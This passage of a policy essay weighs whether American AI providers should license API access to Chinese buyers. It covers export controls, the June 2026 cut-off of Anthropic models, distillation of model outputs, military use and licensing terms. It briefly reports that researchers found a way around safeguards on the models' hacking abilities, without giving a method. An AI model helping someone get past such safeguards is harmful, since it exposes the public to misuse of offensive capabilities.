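The seller can also reserve the right to end access, and a cutoff can happen quickly. On Friday 12 June 2026, a US Commerce Department letter ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order followed reports that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

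Two weeks later the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls them the first export controls used to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. A licence with named users would have allowed a more precise cut-off, because the seller would already know whose access to end.

It's unclear whether the US government can require a licence for API access in general. Rozenshtein finds the legal authority for the June order plausible. Mayer Brown calls it novel, since BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and a bill to give BIS power over remote access was still before Congress. In November 2026 the government added a licence requirement for data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. BIS (2026)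 described the rule as a measure on remote access to chips and servers. The rule also removed an unenforced control on exporting model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For now, an American provider faces fewer clear legal limits on selling API access in China than on renting out chips there.

Cutting off API access stops new answers, but the buyer keeps the answers it already has and whatever its models have learned from them. Threatening to cut off access is therefore a poor way to deter training, because a buyer that expects to lose access has a reason to collect as much as it can beforehand.

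The leak would also resume with each new model. Once a buyer has copied most of what it can from one model, more answers from that model add little, as the experiments with models distilled from R1 suggested. A new model's answers contain skills that the old ones didn't. CNAS argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distill.

A seller could avoid this by licensing one fixed model, but a buyer that is five months behind and improving as fast as the leader would match that model in five months and stop paying. To keep the customer, the seller has to keep offering newer models.

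### Direct use

A licensee might never train on most of the tokens it buys. In the example with 1% diverted, the other 99% are answers that people read or programs use. The buyer benefits from these answers without training on them, so this isn't capability leakage, but the seller may have just as much reason to worry about it.

AI research is the hardest case. Wildeford and Bearman argue in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that better coding agents speed up AI development by generating training data, writing software for building models and automating tests. They mean agents that Chinese companies have distilled, but a Chinese lab could get the same help by paying for an American agent. If Claude fixed a fault in the lab's training program, the fix would still work after the licence ended. A clause that only bans training on the model's outputs would allow such help,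 so the seller would have to exclude AI developers, or AI research, altogether.

A licence helps the buyer only to the extent that it offers more than the buyer could get anyway. CNAS notes that MiniMax already says its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. If a Chinese lab's own agent is nearly as good at the same work, a licence would speed up its research only slightly.

Militaries have a good reason to distil a model rather than use it directly, because every API request passes through the provider's computers. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) summarises a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patent applications. In one case, a unit of the Chinese military used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise source code, then used the summaries to train a small model that could run on military networks. Researchers at a university with links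 to the weapons industry used Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a program that monitors social media.

Both teachers were old or small models, and summarising code is a fairly modest skill. Still, these cases show why a ban on direct military use wouldn't achieve much by itself. The buyer could accept the ban, have a civilian institute collect the teacher's answers and run the student model on its own machines.

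Using the model directly for hacking is more dangerous. If it finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, the buyer can exploit that flaw until someone fixes it, even after the seller cuts off access. The seller might discover what happened from its logs, but perhaps too late to prevent harm.

A rival is less likely to depend on a licensed API in combat. Wildeford and Bearman cite reports that American forces used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president and in strikes on Iran, so the models evidently have military value. But China would be foolish to run a military operation on a system that an American company could monitor and switch off.

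### The case for refusing

CNAS argues for denying the accused companies all access. It wants the president to declare a national emergency and gain the power to bar American firms from providing AI services to designated foreign developers. That would rule out even a carefully written licence for DeepSeek. CNAS argues that the skills end up in China's military and surveillance systems. It also thinks AI may soon speed up AI research substantially, so help given now could be worth much more than the same help a few years ago.

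This is a strong argument against selling to AI developers, but it applies less to selling to a hospital, because CNAS's proposed order targets companies that extract skills through unauthorized access.

IAPS is more cautious. It acknowledges that people disagree about how serious the threat is, since a teacher model's answers can interact unpredictably with a student model's existing training and don't always improve the student. It still recommends acting early because the potential harm is large. One reader of Wildeford and Bearman's article objected that they treat distillation as an existential threat to the industry while admitting that nobody knows its true effect.

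The objection is fair about the article's tone, but uncertainty is a reason for caution when a seller can't reverse its decision. A provider can refuse this year and still sell next year, but it can't take back answers it has already sold. Caution doesn't justify ignoring covert access, though, because refusing to sell protects very little if the same companies get the same answers through resellers.

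Anthropic has restricted access the most in practice. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that no American AI company had limited sales to China in this way before. Under its latest rules, in force since 12 November 2026, Anthropic can refuse access because of a user's location or a company's ownership. The rules don't work perfectly, as some users said Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified their identity with a Chinese passport, while others could still use Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

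The ban treats a Chinese hospital and a Chinese AI lab alike. This seemingly crude rule has some justification, because the state could pass the model's answers to the hospital on to the lab. The strength of that justification depends on what the hospital asks, since DeepSeek would gain little from summaries of patients' notes.

Refusing to sell access also helps competitors. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, argued that the June cut-off drew the world's attention to China's open models. But that order covered all foreigners. A ban on China alone would give customers in Europe or India much less reason to leave.

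### The case for selling

The best-developed arguments for selling access are about chips. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) proposes letting Chinese customers use American chips remotely. The chips would stay in American hands, and cloud companies would earn rent while being able to check their customers and shut off access at any time. Each renewal would also be a chance to negotiate. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* argues that renting out chips in American data centres could earn at least as much as exporting them, with less risk.

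API access gives the seller even more control in one respect than renting out chips, because an API customer can only send requests, while a customer who rents chips can run any program, including one that trains a model. But an API customer might learn from a leading model's answers, which it couldn't do from the chips themselves. The analogy is therefore a better argument for selling API access for direct use than for selling it to someone who might train on the answers.

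China's government has drawn a similar line. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies that would cover deploying certain models abroad but not access through APIs, websites or apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with the state broadcaster explained the difference as providing a service versus transferring the technology behind it. This is some evidence that a government can see API sales as acceptable. But Chinese companies are behind the leaders and publish many of their weights, so they have much less to lose from distillation than OpenAI or Anthropic.

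The licence in the example would bring in $180 million a year, which would be useful but not decisive. That is about 1% of the $18 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic have together spent on computing for research since 2024, according to Epoch AI data that IAPS cites. A larger allowance would bring in more money, but it would also let the buyer collect training data faster.

Some supporters of exports also hope to keep China dependent on American technology. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* warns that strict chip controls push American suppliers out of the top of the world's biggest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* compares the supply of AI tokens to earlier satellite networks, which gave the countries that ran them influence over those that relied on them.

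Little in Chinese policy so far supports this hope. American regulators approved sales of advanced chips to some Chinese companies, but the Chinese authorities didn't let their AI companies buy them, according to Brookings' *Ball game’s over* (2026). Just Security notes that DeepSeek trains on American chips while adapting its models to run on Chinese ones. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* argues that Beijing wants to use high-end American chips for as long as it can while it builds up its own industry.

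Dependence on a model is weaker still. An engineer can often switch an app from one API to another by changing a few lines of code, and Chinese developers offer good models for free. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) points out that China also hasn't approved any American model for domestic use. It long tolerated people reaching them through foreign proxies, but by July 2026 it was telling users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that it said allowed American surveillance. If a seller offered a licence, Beijing might not let anyone sign it. MacCarthy adds that the June cut-off showed every foreign customer that it could lose access to American models overnight.

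A better reason to sell is that it could make distillers easier to spot. A licence could draw ordinary Chinese customers away from the resellers, removing much of the harmless traffic that now hides the distillers. This only helps if a programmer in Shanghai would prefer the licence to a reseller, which probably means it has to include coding. The logs of licensed customers would have limited intelligence value, because sensible buyers would keep their secrets out of requests that an American company can read.

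The seller could also bargain with access. Just Security suggests that Washington should ease its proposed sanctions on Chinese labs if they make verifiable commitments to stop distillation campaigns and dismantle their networks of false accounts. A seller could ask for the same commitments in return for a licence, and the reduction in $C_1$ might be worth more than the fees. However, the seller's leverage comes from the new models the buyer wants, which also have the most to copy.

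A promise not to train on the answers would also protect the provider only to the extent that it could be enforced in China. Cheung describes a proposal by a Chinese legal scholar, Han Shuo, for a compulsory licence that would let Chinese companies distill foreign models for a set fee, even if the foreign companies objected. Beijing hasn't adopted the idea. If it did, an American provider could not realistically enforce a ban on training in a Chinese court, and it would do better to choose the model and the price on the assumption that the buyer will train on whatever it receives.
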